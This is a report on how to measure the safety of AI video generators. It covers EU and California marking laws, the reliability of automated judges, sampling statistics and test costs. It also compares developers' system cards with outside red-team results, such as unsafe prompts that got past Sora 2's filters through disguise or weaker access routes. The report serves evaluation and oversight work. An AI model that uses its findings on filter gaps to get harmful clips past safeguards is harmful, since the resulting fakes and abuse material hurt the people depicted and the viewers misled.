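The European Union and California have both begun, after delays, to require marks on generated content. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark this content in a form that software can detect. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply, and this was its only extension to Article 50, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, confirmed on 2 December that this period had ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

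California's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed it to 2 August and added duties for later years.

| In force from | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: developers of new generators | Machine-readable marks |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: organisations and professionals who make deepfakes | A clear label |
| 2 August 2026 | California: generators with over a million monthly users | A hidden mark, an optional visible mark and a free public detector |
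| 2 December 2026 | EU: developers of generators on the market before August | Machine-readable marks |
| 1 January 2027 | California: large online platforms | Detect and show standard provenance data, and don't knowingly strip it |
| 1 January 2027 | California: sites that offer models for download | Don't knowingly offer generators that fail to add the required marks |
| 1 January 2028 | California: makers of new cameras and phones | Offer users a hidden record of the recording's origin |

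California can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) confirms that the first set of Californian duties took effect on 2 August. Ten days later, Indicator found that seven of 13 companies had no public detector, which suggests that early compliance was poor.

In Europe, content in circulation before 2 August doesn't need a mark, according to the law firm Cobalt (2026), so many unmarked clips will legally remain online. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code to help companies comply with the marking rules. Companies that follow the code use several layers of marking, including signed metadata, as Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains.

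Neither law sets a threshold for how robust a mark must be. The EU requires marks that are robust "as far as technically feasible", and California requires hidden marks that are extremely hard to remove, with a similar exception. A developer could use a mark that most platforms destroy and still formally comply, so testers should choose a threshold before the test and publish it with the results.

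California's platform rule covers provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from a standards body. That probably includes C2PA but may exclude a company's private watermark.

### Whether marks reach the people who deceive

Critics of provenance marking argue that it mostly labels videos made by honest users. Someone planning a fraud can use an open-weight model and leave out the watermarking step, or use a service that adds no mark. An advertising agency that uses a mainstream product gets a label on every clip. If labels become common, viewers may also start to trust unlabelled videos, which would make unmarked fakes more convincing.

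That objection is strong when marks are meant to stop determined criminals, but weaker when they are meant to limit the way false clips often spread. The three viral Sora videos still carried their logos, so whoever posted them hadn't tried to hide their origin. A clear platform label might have stopped some viewers from believing them, and a journalist could have identified the source at once. Many people who share such clips don't intend to deceive anyone, and these are the people a label can inform. The watermarks ByteDance added to Seedance are useful for the same reason, though they won't stop a careful forger.

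Developers should therefore claim that marks reduce a risk only where the test supports it. A mark that survives ordinary sharing reduces the risk from casual deception, but it does not justify relaxing the filters for fraud or election fakes, because the people making those clips have a motive to remove the mark.

Marking real footage could eventually help too. If a politician called a news agency's video fake, the agency could use the camera's signature to show where it came from. But California's camera rule covers only devices first produced for sale there from 2028, and people will keep using older phones for years. Most videos will therefore lack a camera signature for a long time, and viewers won't be able to conclude anything from its absence.

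## Judging clips and counting failures

A judge scoring a chatbot's answer reads the same words the user received and only has to decide whether they break a rule. A judge scoring a clip first has to work out what is in it, such as whether a knife touches a man's arm or passes behind it, whether a woman is 16 or 25, or whether a voice is a particular senator's. Two judges can agree about the rule and still score a clip differently because they saw or heard different things.

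Many automated judges also get less information than a viewer does. T2VSafetyBench's judge, for example, received only sampled frames and no audio. Other judges use a written description of the clip, so any mistake in it carries over into the verdict. If the description reads "a man lies on a kitchen floor", the judge can't tell whether he is asleep or dead.

### Where automated judges go wrong

Current models make more mistakes perceiving a picture than reasoning about it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated runs and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and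 extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text.

The 73% is a share of the errors, not an error rate. The test used text and still pictures and started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it can't be used to predict how often a judge will misread a clip. It does suggest having the judge describe the clip before giving a verdict. If the description is wrong, rewriting the rule won't help. It is also worth running the judge several times on each clip and having a person review any clip whose verdict changes.

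Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles and attributed 53% of them to perception and only 5% to faulty logic. When five or more models failed the same puzzle, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. A majority vote cancels out only the errors that differ from judge to judge. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy, using 2,876 questions in categories that include visual tracking.

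### How often they agree with people

Automated judges usually agree with human reviewers when the output is text. GPT-4o-mini matched human labels on 93% of 200 chatbot replies in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026). It also matched them on 92% of 50 replies in *Reading Scene States* (2026), a study of models that accept images but answer in text.

Agreement was lower on generated images. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), 20 volunteers labelled images that the model Qwen3-VL-8B had also scored. With four possible labels, the model matched the human majority on 62.2% of the 328 images that had at least three human votes. Merging "safe" and "partial" raised agreement to 82.6%, so more than half of the disagreements were between those two labels.

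In the largest comparison on video, by Jiang and colleagues, three automated judges and three experts scored the same clips. Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 38.5% of them harmful, Doubao 49.0% and Qwen 58.5%, so the choice of judge could move the result by 20 percentage points. A majority of the automated judges labeled 49.0% of the clips harmful, while a majority of the experts labeled 75.6% harmful, so the two majority votes differed on at least 26.6% of the clips.

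| Generator | Harmful, by majority of automated judges | Harmful, by majority of experts |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 54.7% | 91.7% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 54.4% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 40.1% | 51.9% |

The experts found a 13-point difference in how often LTX-2 and daVinci-MagiHuman produced harmful clips, but a tester who relied on the automated judges would have concluded that the rates were equal.

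The automated judges in that study missed harmful writing and symbols inside the frame, as well as harm that depended on picture and sound together. *VPA-Guard* (2026) compared an automated judge's scores with those of three experts and found that changes over time were hardest to grade, partly because the harm emerged gradually. It still rates the judge as highly reliable overall, but advises that people may need to check ambiguous clips. Testers should have people review extra clips in these difficult categories, because an average over all categories will overstate the judge's reliability on them.

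The direction of the errors varies too. In the study of 200 chatbot replies, 13 of the judge's 14 errors were harmful replies that it called safe. The image judge caught most full violations, but it also labeled many images as full violations that people had put in other categories. So a tester can't treat an automated score as either a minimum or a maximum for the true failure rate.

A judge that has done well on one set of clips may do worse on another. Ma and colleagues justified using GPT-4o for SafeGen-Bench by citing earlier research in which its scores correlated highly with people's. This is weaker evidence than checking the judge on the clips being scored, because newer generators produce different pictures and mistakes.

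### When the totals match but the verdicts don't

A judge and human reviewers can find the same number of harmful clips while disagreeing about which ones are harmful. Suppose the judge flags 300 of 1,200 clips, and people who watch all 1,200 also find 300 harmful. If 45 of the judge's flags are wrong and it missed 45 other harmful clips, the totals match even though 90 of its verdicts are mistaken. Similarly, Zou and colleagues report automated and human rates of 20.86% and 19.35% for TrajShield on Sora 2. Those rates would fit agreement on anywhere from 60% to 98% of the clips.

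The cancelling stops when the true rate changes. If a is the true share of harmful clips, r the judge's recall and f the share of harmless clips it wrongly flags, then on average

measured rate = r·a + f·(1 − a)

In the example, r is 85%, f is 5% and a is 25%, so the measured rate is 25%. With the same judge, a safer generator with a true rate of 5% would have a measured rate of 9%, nearly double the true one. Even a generator that never produced a harmful clip would have a measured rate of 5%.

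The judge's error rates can also differ between generators. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example of two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of the outputs from both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe outputs, while the figures for the second system are 90% and 30%. Testers should therefore measure r and f separately for each generator, and for each defence they compare. They can then estimate the true rate by rearranging the formula:

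a = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Percentage agreement can also make a poor judge look good. If 95% of clips are harmless, a judge that passes everything will agree with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p, with the agreement e that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Reading Scene States*, the judge counted 72% of attacks as successful and people counted 80%, so they would agree on about 63% of attacks by chance. Their 92% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78.

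### A scoring procedure

A written rule should tell reviewers both what counts as harmful and what doesn't. Jiang and colleagues told their experts that a related object or topic wasn't enough, nor was an ambiguous gesture, and that they shouldn't imagine what might happen after the clip ended. A clip counted as harmful only if it showed the harm the request was meant to produce. This is a sensible way to score attacks, but a clip could contain some other harm and still be labelled "safe". Testers who use such a rule should add a separate label for harm that nobody requested.

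Severity levels keep a shove and a killing from counting equally. For violence, a scale might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | Two men argue without touching |
| 1 | One man shoves the other, and nobody is hurt |
| 2 | One man beats the other, leaving visible injuries |
| 3 | The camera lingers on a killing |

If the product's rules forbid levels 2 and 3, only clips at those levels should count as successes in the attack success rate. The tester should still publish the count at each level, so that readers who would set a different threshold can recalculate the rate. An average severity score is less useful, because it would give three clips of a shove the same weight as one clip of a killing.

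Reviewers should work without knowing which generator made the clip, whether a defence was on, or what the automated judge and their colleagues decided. They need the prompt for some decisions, such as whether the user wanted gore, so they can score each clip first without the prompt and then with it. To check whether the automated judge is judging the prompt instead of the clip, the tester can pair harmful prompts with harmless clips and see if it marks the clips as harmful.

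Three reviewers per clip can settle disagreements by vote. Jiang and colleagues' experts rarely needed to vote, but each had at least four years of experience in AI safety research and had trained on the definitions. Less experienced reviewers will probably disagree more often.

Reviewers can watch a sample of the clips, which also limits their exposure to disturbing ones, but the sample has to include clips that the automated judge passed. In the example with 1,200 clips, suppose reviewers watch 100 of the 300 flagged clips and 100 of the 900 passed ones. They find 85 harmful clips in the first group and five in the second. Scaling up gives estimates of 255 harmful clips among all those flagged and 45 among all those passed. The second estimate is very uncertain, because five in 100 is consistent with anything from about 15 to 100 harmful clips among the 900. The tester should therefore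 spend most of any extra reviewing time on passed clips.

The prompts also need checking. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends testing them on a positive control, a model already known to be capable of the harm. For video, that could be the generator without its safeguards. If the prompts rarely produce harmful clips even there, a clean result on the full product is weak evidence that its safeguards work.

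### Several seeds for each prompt

A seed is a number that fixes the random noise from which a clip starts, so a new seed gives a new clip. In Cao and colleagues' experiments on frame order, the result changed from one seed to another for 32% of the harmful ideas. With the benchmark's own wording, they ran 52 sequential-action prompts with four seeds each, and 17 of those prompts produced the 26 harmful clips that passed the filter. A test with a single seed would have found only six or seven of those 17 prompts on average.

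Chatbot responses to the same prompt vary too, though testers can reduce the variation by lowering the setting that controls randomness. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each chatbot prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of them, and recommends at least three samples per prompt. Three clips per prompt is a reasonable minimum for video as well.

If testers choose a prompt because it worked with one seed, they shouldn't also count that clip as a result, because doing so inflates the success rate. When Cao and colleagues scored selected prompts on the seeds used to select them, the success rate was 46.7%, compared with 7.5% per clip on fresh seeds. Jiang and colleagues used a fixed seed for LTX-2 and daVinci-MagiHuman, which makes those runs easier to repeat but doesn't show how much the results depend on the seed.

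Several clips from one prompt also carry less information than the same number of clips from different prompts. Kaur gives the standard adjustment for n results in groups of m:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. A value of about 0.2 would produce the pattern in the 52 sequential-action prompts. At that value, 2,100 clips from 700 prompts with three seeds each give about as much information as 1,500 independent clips.

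### How the denominator changes the rate

Jiang and colleagues got harmful videos from Seedance 2.0 for 34% of the requests they sent, and these made up 52% of the videos they got back. Both figures are correct, but only the first takes into account the requests the service blocked. Comparing one product's percentage of requests with another's percentage of returned videos would therefore be meaningless.

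Testers can avoid this confusion by separately counting harmful clips and three kinds of safe result: blocked, failed (the generator couldn't draw what the prompt described) and harmless. If an attempt ends in a time-out or server error, the tester should leave it out of these counts and run it again. Suppose a test of 700 prompts with three seeds each produces 900 blocked attempts, 200 failed clips, 700 harmless ones and 300 harmful ones. The harmful clips come from 180 prompts, and 40 of those prompts produced a harmful clip with all three seeds.

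| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful clips per attempt | 300 of 2,100 | 14.3% |
| Harmful clips per clip delivered | 300 of 1,200 | 25.0% |
| Harmful clips per competent clip (failed ones left out) | 300 of 1,000 | 30.0% |
| Prompts with at least one harmful clip | 180 of 700 | 25.7% |
| Prompts with three harmful clips | 40 of 700 | 5.7% |

From the same test, someone who wanted the product to look safe could publish 5.7% and a critic could publish 30%. The rate per attempt is the best headline figure for a whole product because it reflects everything the safety stack did. The rate per competent clip is more useful for predicting what will happen when the generator improves. Readers can work out any of these rates themselves if they have all four counts and the results for each prompt.

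The same problem affects published chatbot tests. Kaur describes a model card in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response from Claude 2. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number that were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the figure that matters most to users.

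### What a small sample can show

If a safeguard misses five of 200 harmful items, its measured miss rate is 2.5%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well, which here is about 0.8% to 5.7%. If the true rate were 0.8%, five or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 5.7%, five or fewer would be equally rare. The true miss rate could therefore be more than twice the measured rate.

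This is about the sample size of OpenAI's 2024 nudity test of the first Sora, which reported catching 97.25% after the input checks and 97.59% after the output checks. In a sample of 200, the difference of 0.34 percentage points would be about two-thirds of a clip, so the sample can't have been exactly 200. A sample of 291 would produce both percentages, with eight misses after the input checks and seven after the output checks, a difference of one clip.

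Even that wouldn't show how much the output scan adds. If it caught one of the eight samples that reached it, its recall could be anywhere from 0.3% to 53%. To measure this second layer, the tester has to switch off the first and give the scan a few hundred clips that people have confirmed as violations.

A test with no failures also has an interval. If a service failed on 1% of attempts, 300 independent trials would produce no failures 4.9% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials therefore can't rule out a rate near 1%. The rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3 divided by the number of trials.

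Comparing two versions of a product takes even more trials. According to Kaur, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,700 prompts for each version. In a test of a few hundred clips, the tester could easily miss that improvement.

All these limits apply only to prompts like those in the test, so even a test with no failures sets no upper limit on failures with other kinds of prompts. Kaur found that the prompts in two chatbot benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks.

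### Why repeated attempts aren't independent

A miss rate of 4% sounds low, but users can try again. If every try were independent, a person who made 25 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.96²⁵ = 0.64

In practice, the chance could be much lower or higher. An input filter usually gives the same result for the same words, so if it blocks a prompt once, it will probably block it all 25 times. In the extreme case, 4% of prompts always work and the rest never do, so a user who keeps repeating one randomly chosen prompt has only a 4% chance of ever succeeding. Cao and colleagues' results for sequential action fall between that case and fully independent tries. The success rate was 12.5% per clip, so with independent tries, 41% of prompts would have succeeded at least once in four tries. The actual figure was 33%.

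People also learn from refusals, so someone who changes the request after each one may do better on the tenth try than on the first. But a service that suspends accounts may stop them before then. Testers should therefore measure repeated attempts directly and report the share of prompts that succeed within 1, 3, 10 and 25 tries.

Kaur argues that when a tester adapts each prompt to the last result, the prompts are not independent, so the whole session counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred prompts. Estimating a failure rate for such sessions requires several testers who each start afresh.

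Comparisons between attack methods also have to allow each method the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a chatbot study that reported 89% success for one method and 31% for another, but the first had 392 tries per prompt and the second had one. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

### What a test costs

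If every clip is eight seconds long, the test of 700 prompts with three seeds each produces 2,100 clips, or 16,800 seconds of video. At the prices TrustList lists for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 720p video costs about seven cents a second.

| | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2,100 eight-second clips | 16,800 seconds × 5,792 tokens × $12 per million | About $1,168 |
| 2,100 chatbot replies | 2,100 × 500 tokens × $9 per million | About $9.45 |

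The video test costs about 124 times as much. A company can afford that, but a student may not be able to, and larger tests soon become expensive for anyone. Detecting the drop from 1% to 0.5% would take about 7,400 clips across the two versions and cost roughly $4,100. An attacker, by contrast, can make 25 tries for about $14.

Human review can cost more than generation. Watching all 2,100 clips once takes four hours and 40 minutes. If a reviewer needs a minute per clip to watch it, replay the difficult parts and record a score, three reviewers who each score every clip need a total of 105 hours, which costs $3,150 at $30 an hour. A 500-token chatbot reply takes at least as long to read, but testers can leave more of that reading to an automated judge.

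Reviewing only a sample of the clips costs less. If three people check 300 flagged clips and 300 of the passed ones, the work takes 30 hours and costs $900. For the same $1,168 in generation costs, the tester could also run 2,100 different prompts once instead of 700 prompts three times. That would give a more precise overall rate but wouldn't show which prompts fail only some of the time. A reasonable compromise is to run most prompts once and use extra seeds on a random subset and on the most serious harms. The tester should choose both groups before seeing any results and report them separately, because pooling them would give the serious harms too much weight in the overall rate.

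## What developers' published safety reports show, and how outside tests compare

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards or model cards, which are released with a model and describe how the company tested it. The developer decides which tests to run and which results to publish. An outsider who doubts a figure in a chatbot's card can cheaply run their own test, but video tests cost far more, so readers of a video generator's card depend more on what the developer chose to include.

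### What OpenAI and Google have published

The table covers five cards for video generators and one for an image generator, which OpenAI tested with a method that would also work for video.

| System and card date | Who tested | Harms with results | Sample | Main safety result | Over-refusal | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, December 2024 | OpenAI and outside testers | Nudity, election deception, detection of under-18s | About 200, 500 and 5,000 | 97.59% of nudity samples stopped | No direct rate for nudity or elections | C2PA, visible mark by default |
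| Veo 3, May 2025 | Google and outside specialists | Policy violations, bias, dangerous capabilities | None given | In words only | None given | SynthID |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | OpenAI and outside testers | Six categories | "Thousands" of prompts | Recall of 95.10% to 99.70% | 0.89% to 5.40% | C2PA, moving mark, internal search |
| Veo 3.1 Lite, April 2026 | Google | None listed | None given | No decline from Veo 3.1 | None given | None given |
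| Gemini Omni Flash, May 2026 | Google's specialist teams, automated red teaming | None listed | None given | None given | None given | SynthID |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | OpenAI, automated | Nine categories | None given | Unsafe image shown for 1.09% or 1.41% of prompts, depending on the model | None given | C2PA, SynthID |

The table does not cover ByteDance, Kuaishou, xAI, Amazon, Meta, Adobe or Google's image models, though these companies may have published safety information. For Runway, McDowell reports how fast the checks on real-time video run, but not what share of harmful scenes they catch.

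None of the cards gives a survival rate for its provenance marks. According to the 2024 card, OpenAI let paying users download Sora videos without the visible mark because artists said it got in the way of their work. For those videos, OpenAI relied on the C2PA metadata.

Google gives sample sizes for quality but not for safety. According to Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), human raters compared clips from 1,003 prompts for video and 527 for video with sound. The safety findings are all in words. Testers found violations of Google's content policies, and the company fixed "specific issues" before launch. It didn't list them, so a later tester can't check whether the same problems have come back. (Google's separate technical report on Veo 3 does have counts for bias.)

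Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) gives its safety results in one sentence, stating that the company "did not see safety regression" compared with Veo 3.1. That result is only as reassuring as the test was large, since a few hundred prompts could easily miss a doubling of a low failure rate. The card refers readers to the Veo 3 card for its testing method, but that card has no failure rate either.

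For Gemini Omni Flash, Google DeepMind described its testing in more detail. It ran evaluations throughout training, had specialists from outside the development team attack the model, and used automated red teaming to broaden its coverage. But the May 2026 model card contains no safety figures, not even the number of prompts, so readers can't tell from it how well the model did on these tests. This criticism applies only to the May version, which Google has since revised.

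### How OpenAI scored Sora 2's safeguards

To test Sora 2's safeguards, OpenAI took thousands of hostile prompts from targeted red teaming and sorted them by policy area and type of use. It ran the prompts through the helpful-only version of the model, graded the resulting clips, and used them to build an automated test. It then ran the production safety stack on the clips' frames, captions and audio transcripts, and counted its mistakes.

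Generating the clips without safeguards produced enough unsafe material to test the stack. OpenAI then reported the stack's recall and the share of benign clips the stack allowed. The over-refusal rate is 100% minus that share.

| Category | Unsafe clips blocked (recall) | Unsafe clips missed | Benign clips blocked (over-refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 3.96% | 3.80% |
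| Sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 3.18% | 0.89% |

Self-harm has the best recall and the worst over-refusal, which would make sense if OpenAI set a strict threshold there. A threshold can't explain the difference between the two sexual categories, because the stack had higher recall and less over-refusal when the clip used someone's likeness. The extra classifiers OpenAI applied to videos of real people may be the reason, or those clips may have been easier to judge.

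Publishing both rates is the best feature of this card, because the last column would show if the safety stack blocked too much. But the benign clips seem to have come from the same hostile prompts as the unsafe ones, so the column may not show how often ordinary users were wrongly refused.

It is also unclear whether the figures include the input filter. OpenAI labels them "at output", which in the 2024 card meant the input and output checks together, but the Sora 2 card describes a scan of finished clips. If the figures exclude the input filter, the full product would have stopped more unsafe requests than the table suggests, and more harmless ones too.

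A more serious concern is that OpenAI may have tested its safety stack on some of the same attacks it had used to tune it. OpenAI used what it learned from red teaming to adjust its prompt filters, blocklists and classifier thresholds, and the test prompts also came from red teaming. The card doesn't state that OpenAI kept the tuning and test prompts separate. If they overlapped, the stack's recall against new attacks would probably be lower than in the test.

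The outside testers also looked at wrongdoing and youth safety, which the table leaves out, and at the use of people's likenesses, where the table's only result concerns sexual content. The table has no row for misinformation either, so when Rubinson and Chomnalez got Sora 2 to make videos of 16 out of 20 false news claims two weeks after the card came out, their result didn't contradict any figure in the card.

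### What missing counts can hide

OpenAI doesn't report the number of clips behind any row. The 95.52% for political persuasion could mean that 64 of 67 clips were blocked, or 640 of 670. With 67 clips, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 0.9% to 12.5%; with 670, it could be from about 3% to 6%. The "thousands" of prompts make the larger sample more likely, but not certain.

The first Sora's election filter is a good historical example, because the percentages almost give away the counts. The filter was a language model that looked for deceptive election content, and the service blocked whatever it flagged. On about 500 synthetic prompts, OpenAI reported a recall of 98.23% and a precision of 88.80%. If there were exactly 500 prompts, only three sets of whole numbers fit both figures:

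| Forbidden prompts | Caught | Missed | Permitted prompts | Wrongly flagged | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 111 | 2 | 387 | 14 | 3.6% |
| 226 | 222 | 4 | 274 | 28 | 10.2% |
| 339 | 333 | 6 | 161 | 42 | 26.1% |

The filter may therefore have blocked either one permitted prompt in 28 or more than one in four, a difference that users such as satirists and local news stations would notice. OpenAI could have resolved the uncertainty by publishing one more figure.

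The 2024 card also leaves out results that OpenAI probably had. It mentions internal evaluations for self-harm and violence but gives figures only for nudity, election content and the under-18 classifier.

OpenAI's image cards are better on this point. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI divides the outcomes of its hostile prompts into three groups that add up to 100%. With the model called Sunburst, 77.0% led to a safe image, the stack blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe image that the user would have seen. Leaving out the safe images, the stack stopped about 95% of the rest. The same test therefore supports both "95% blocked" and "1% got through". (The 95% is approximate, because the stack stopped some requests before any image existed, and those images might have been harmless.)

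The second way of counting makes a weakness easier to see. Only 2.86% of prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing led to an unsafe image, but most of these prompts would have led to safe images even without the stack. The stack stopped 78% of the rest, compared with 99% for sexual content.

The perfect score for extremism is also uncertain. Neither new model showed an unsafe image in response to these prompts, but the percentages in that row fit a set of just 39 prompts, or a multiple of 39. If there were only 39, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

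OpenAI also tested whether the changes since Images 2.0 could be due to chance. The share of unsafe images shown fell from 1.64% to 1.09%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Images 2.0 card had reported a rate of 0.87% in standard mode, so OpenAI has published two failure rates for the same product, one nearly double the other. Comparing figures from different companies' cards is even riskier.

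OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, which can also make animated GIFs (OpenAI, *Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). The company's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for it. It matters whether the tests in that card judged GIFs as sequences, because a scan designed for still images can miss harm that emerges across frames.

### Over 95% blocked, yet 91% of attacks succeeded

OpenAI reported that Sora 2's safeguards blocked more than 95% of unsafe clips in every category. Zou and colleagues ran 700 unsafe prompts on Sora 2 before testing TrajShield, their prompt-rewriting defence, and 90.71% succeeded. The gap is as wide within individual categories, though the two sources' definitions don't match exactly.

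| OpenAI's category | Unsafe clips missed | Nearest benchmark category | Prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no likeness | 3.96% | Pornography | 96% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | Violence; gore | 92%; 100% |
| Political persuasion | 4.48% | Political sensitivity | 88% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | Discrimination | 82% |

**Denominators** are the obvious suspect, because OpenAI counted unsafe clips and Zou and colleagues counted prompts. But this difference should make the outside figure lower. If u is the share of prompts that would produce an unsafe clip without a safety stack, then

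attack success rate = u × (1 − recall)

Even if every prompt would have produced an unsafe clip, a recall of 95.10% would limit attack success to 4.9%.

Zou and colleagues probably did not drop blocked requests from their totals. They used 50 prompts per category, and every undefended rate in their table is a multiple of 2%, as it would be if each were a share of 50. Dropping blocked requests would have left uneven totals and percentages that didn't fit this pattern. The researchers could still have retried blocked prompts until they got a video.

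The gap doesn't come from judges misreading the clips either, since the automated judge and the human reviewers produced nearly the same overall rate on Sora 2. But OpenAI's graders were applying OpenAI's rules, so they might have disagreed with both.

Surprisingly, Zou and colleagues reached a 90.71% success rate on Sora 2 with plainly worded prompts, which should be easier to block than the hostile ones OpenAI's testers wrote. Two methods of disguising harmful prompts raised the rate only to 93% and 95%. A working input filter would have blocked many of the plain prompts, so disguising them would have raised the rate more. On a separate set of 50 prompts based on real unsafe videos, Sora 2's rate was no higher than 44%, so the 90.71% partly reflects the choice of benchmark.

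Different rules account for some of the gap between OpenAI's results and T2VSafetyBench's. The benchmark defines violence broadly, so a sword fight could count as a successful attack even if OpenAI allowed it. Suppose that Sora's safety system blocked 95% of the clips that broke OpenAI's rules and let through 97% of the others. It could then have let through 90.71% of the benchmark's clips only if no more than about 7% of them broke OpenAI's rules. Pornography and public figures alone make up 14% of the prompts, and OpenAI's system card describes safeguards against both, yet 48 of the 50 pornography prompts and 46 of the 50 public-figure prompts succeeded.

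The remaining possible explanations are the access route and the test date. Zou and colleagues don't say in their main text whether they reached Sora 2 through the app, OpenAI's API or another company's service. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) reports that some prompts to Veo 3.1 were flagged in Google's Gemini and Flow apps, but none were flagged through the API. The reporters also found that Sora 2 refused to show an unnamed "politician in a suit" dancing the Macarena. It is hard to believe that a service this cautious, with the same settings, would have accepted 46 of 50 prompts about public figures.

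OpenAI's figures date from September 2025 and the TrajShield paper from May 2026. The safeguards may have changed in between, as OpenAI had warned they might. Zou and colleagues' references show that they consulted OpenAI's Sora 2 announcement in late April 2026, but the references don't show when they made the clips.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers used a route with weaker filters than the app's, and that the benchmark's broader rules added to the count. Readers can use the documents to check only the denominators, the judges' agreement and part of the difference in rules. The researchers would have to provide the route, settings, dates and number of tries, and OpenAI would have to provide its prompts. The two tests can no longer be repeated because OpenAI has discontinued Sora.

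OpenAI's figure is evidence of how well its stack recognised the kinds of clips its own testers had found, while the figure from Zou and colleagues is evidence that at least one way of using Sora 2 delivered clips that most viewers would consider harmful. Neither is therefore a good estimate of how often a hostile user of the Sora app succeeded.

### Seven models on the same prompts

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven text-to-video models with the same 780 unsafe prompts in 13 categories. Because one team sent every model the same prompts, the results are easier to compare than those from separate tests. Some prompts asked for the harm directly, and others looked harmless but had a harmful purpose. GPT-4o judged ten frames from each clip and agreed with human reviewers 86% of the time.

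They recorded how often each model failed to refuse a request and, separately, how often it produced harmful content.

| Model | Direct: not refused | Direct: harmful | Disguised: not refused | Disguised: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 (open) | 100% | 34% | 100% | 14% |
| CogVideoX-5B (open) | 100% | 45% | 100% | 26% |
| OpenSora 1.2 (open) | 100% | 46% | 100% | 21% |
| Vchitect-2.0 (open) | 100% | 46% | 100% | 19% |
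| Luma (closed) | 58% | 19% | 92% | 14% |
| Pika (closed) | 95% | 52% | 100% | 28% |
| Nova Reel (closed) | 19% | 8% | 54% | 11% |

The open models refused nothing, which fits the earlier point that refusals usually come from the stack. Pika is closed, but it also refused almost nothing and had the highest rates of harmful output of any model tested.

Amazon's Nova Reel had the lowest average, mainly because it refused about four in five direct requests. If the refusal and harmful-clip rates are both shares of all the prompts, roughly 42% of the direct requests it accepted still produced harmful clips. The safety table has no matching figure for permitted prompts, so Nova Reel may also have refused many harmless ones.

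Potter and colleagues write that disguised prompts consistently produced less harm, which they attribute to the models' limited ability. Nova Reel is an exception in their table. Disguise nearly tripled the share of requests it accepted, and its rate of harmful output rose from 8% to 11%. Disguise makes a prompt harder for a filter to recognise and harder for a weak generator to depict. As generators improve, they should have less trouble depicting disguised prompts, and more models may show Nova Reel's pattern.

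Two of the paper's authors work at Amazon, whose model came out best. Readers should know this, just as they should know that OpenAI graded its own model, Sora. The affiliation doesn't make the result wrong, and the researchers released their code so that others can repeat the test.

VMDT also covers flashing that could trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, a harm that none of the OpenAI or Google cards lists. Its scoring method is badly suited to this harm, because ten frames from a clip of several seconds can't show whether the picture flashes several times a second. VMDT also measures bias, which the Veo 3 card describes only in words. All seven models tested over-represented white people in stereotype tests, scoring from 0.22 to 0.72 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Veo was not among them, and all seven are older than the products that people mainly use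 now.

### A small audit that readers can check

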